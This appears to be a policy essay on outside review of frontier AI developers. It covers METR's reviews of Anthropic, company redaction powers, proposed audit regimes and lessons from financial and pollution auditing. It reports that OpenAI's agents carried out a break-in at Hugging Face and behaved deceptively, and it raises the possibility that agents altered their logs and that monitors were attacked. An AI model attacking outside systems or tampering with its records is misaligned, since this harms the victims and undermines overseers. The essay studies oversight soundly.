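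Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual nondisclosure agreement before publication. METR understood informally that the purpose was to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes to the text. Anthropic did revise its own report in response to METR's criticisms. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. The revisions presumably improved Anthropic's report, but readers can't see everything Anthropic first claimed. METR avoided this problem the following spring by publishing two versions of its review.

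The spring review began on 6 March 2026. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April, and it published them on 8 May. This time Anthropic could veto publication as well as redact sensitive passages, but it did neither. METR explains that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

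Anthropic had also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. For example, if an evaluator completes five favourable and five critical reviews, and companies block three of the critical ones, 71% of the published reviews will be favourable instead of half. If the evaluator had announced all ten at the start, readers would know to ask about the missing three.

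METR offered weaker protection in another pilot that spring. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies had to approve any non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions a "silent exit option", which suggests a company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Companies may have been more willing to join on those terms, but readers can't tell from the report whether any left.

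By the autumn, METR had gained the right to freely publish its overall conclusions about risk at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

| METR's work | The company's power over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Publication review | No changes |
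| Anthropic's February 2026 report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions and no veto |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR noted the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Anthropic's pace of research, autumn 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence |

METR's formal independence therefore grew while readers saw less of its evidence. In the autumn METR studied far more sensitive data, so Anthropic wanted to remove more. But the right to publish a conclusion is much less useful to readers if they can't see the reasons for it.

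### What readers lose when a company redacts

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic had made to its own report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The cuts were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in place. METR thought they were reasonable.

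METR (2026) reached a similar view of five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, but disagreed slightly with two of the labels. For example, Anthropic had marked one passage as intellectual property when METR thought it was only commercially sensitive. The disagreement shows that someone outside the company had read the redacted text and checked the reason for hiding it.

In November, METR could offer less reassurance, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German copy of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

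Sam McCandlish's argument about giving competitors a roadmap is weak when applied to dates. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic let METR publish the months when three unreleased models finished training. A competitor would learn very little more from the day a test ended or a committee met.

A company could therefore agree in advance not to redact the dates of tests, internal reports and determinations, except for a specific security risk. It could also give a second team the same access. If both teams separately reached the same conclusion, the public would no longer have to rely on a single organisation's judgment, although it still couldn't check the evidence.

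In October 2026, METR set out its general approach in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which proposes how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence about three matters: internal incidents and whether training might hide worse ones, whether a developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. This evidence suits METR's purpose of telling the public how dangerous the situation is, but it wouldn't necessarily show when a company decided that a model had crossed a threshold. An investigator would have to ask for that separately.

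### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR published an investigation of what OpenAI's agents did during the break-in at Hugging Face. It is probably the best public example of outsiders reconstructing events from a developer's logs.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they took no payment. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because the first data had gaps. They read transcripts of the agents' actions and writing, including their written reasoning, so they could work out the order of the agents' actions without relying only on OpenAI's summary.

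The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for the researchers to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, paid for by OpenAI, to search and summarise the records. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident, did most of this work. In one case, the AI summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive, and the researchers corrected the account after reading further.

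They also couldn't question the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. This limited what they could learn about why the agents acted as they did, but mattered less for establishing the order of events.

METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, mainly the last seven days. That period ended a week before 20 July, when OpenAI says it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. noze lists OpenAI's internal investigation among the subjects outside METR's scope. METR could date what the agents did, but it had no opportunity to establish the facts that matter in a dispute over a reporting deadline: when staff first noticed, who told managers, and whether 20 July was the right date.

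Closing the gap would have required different records, such as security alerts, logs of who opened them, and staff messages from 11 to 20 July. A reviewer with those records might have found that an engineer suspected the truth on 15 July, or that nobody did, and either finding would have been useful.

Investigators must also consider whether the agents altered the logs. In a 6 October post on how AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record their agents' actions as carefully as any critical security system. Hugging Face's own logs could provide a partial check.

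### Audits that companies and governments have proposed

Several recent proposals would give outsiders a more regular role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

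An auditor at the lowest level has to rely a good deal on material the company selects, which could easily include a memo dated 5 June but not the messages from April. An auditor at a higher level would be more likely to see original records. The highest level is closest to what an investigator would need for a dispute over dates, but it is still a future goal. The levels are useful mainly because they stop a company from calling a two-day visit an audit without saying how much the visit can prove.

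The EU code of practice similarly leaves open how much access outside evaluators should get. It asks companies to give them "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access for each. At the first level, evaluators can put questions to the model but receive minimal information about it. At the second, they receive substantial information. At the third, they receive comprehensive information and can also examine the model's internal workings. An evaluator with only the first level of access would have little chance of seeing how the company reached its capability determination.

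Companies often object that wider access would expose secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues respond by suggesting practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and a staff member who handles the evaluators' requests. They also recommend recording which files an evaluator opens, which would protect the company against leaks and later show which documents the evaluator had seen and when.

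Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, could go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them for the whole industry on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR's autumn work at Anthropic was a separate project that had begun well before the pledge.

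Companies have already shown that they can host outsiders for weeks. In work that METR published in March and October 2026, researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses at both companies, but their job didn't include watching anyone decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The details of the new arrangements will determine whether embedded evaluators can do that. An evaluator who can read test results as they arrive and talk to engineers alone would be an excellent witness to a determination. One who receives documents when an assessment calls for them, as in OpenAI's November agreement with four research organisations, may get original files but must still know what to request. Staff might also settle difficult questions before the evaluator enters the room, as people in any organisation can when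 they know someone is taking notes.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against injury claims. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help developers and regulators avoid dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors the right to see a developer's files.

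To check when a company made a capability determination, an auditor needs a legal right to see the original files and the records of when people created and changed them, and to interview staff privately. An auditor who receives only the company's compliance report can confirm that it gives a date, and perhaps that the date is consistent with the rest of the report, but not that the date is correct. The clause on access therefore matters more than the word "audit" in a bill's title, and this applies to Illinois's SB 315 as much as to the Californian proposals.

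The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could hire a respected auditor, show it only summaries, and still claim to have kept its promise.

### When auditors backdate their own records

All these proposals assume that the auditor's own records are sound. In 2021 the US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 because staff in several offices had backdated their sign-offs on audit work papers between 2016 and 2018. The staff changed the date on their own computers, and the firm's software copied that date into the file.

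The case was about the firm's record-keeping and quality controls, not the accuracy of its clients' accounts. But anyone using those files to find out when a reviewer approved work would have got the wrong answer, even though the files came from one of the world's largest accounting firms.

PCAOB rules require work papers to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. After issuing its report, an audit firm has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 previously. After that deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file. Staff can add documents, but they must record the date, their name and the reason. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

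AI reviewers could adopt the same 14-day limit now. METR published its main report on Anthropic's research on 5 November, so the limit would have closed its file on 19 November. Its interview notes would then be much better evidence in a dispute two years later, because METR couldn't have quietly revised them to fit later findings.

However, closing a file doesn't correct a false date already in it, and a deadline gives a late reviewer a motive to backdate. An outside timestamp on each sign-off would have made the backdating at Deloitte much harder. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms and can punish them, but no comparable body inspects the organisations that review AI developers.

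Secrets can also leak from a reviewer's files. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, developers have some reason to prefer that reviewers read documents on site, though reviewers then have fewer copies to rely on if the company later changes its account.

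### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from developers for its risk assessments and evaluations. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. But it accepts access to models and free use of them, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation.

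The need for access may put more pressure on reviewers than money does. A developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and METR can't study private records without an invitation. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that reliance on their goodwill had affected some of its choices, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a serious danger. Still, an accurate review can be gentler than it would have been if the company had no say in the next one.

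Who reviews a company, and on what terms, matters more when the company has money at stake. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November findings came out. Investors and the public had to accept the reviewer, questions and redactions that the company had agreed to.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' honesty can depend on who chooses, pays and checks them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories that normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of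 their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging what an AI model can do. Central payment and rechecking would be fairly easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because only a handful of organisations are qualified to review frontier developers, and several of them already depend on those developers for model access.
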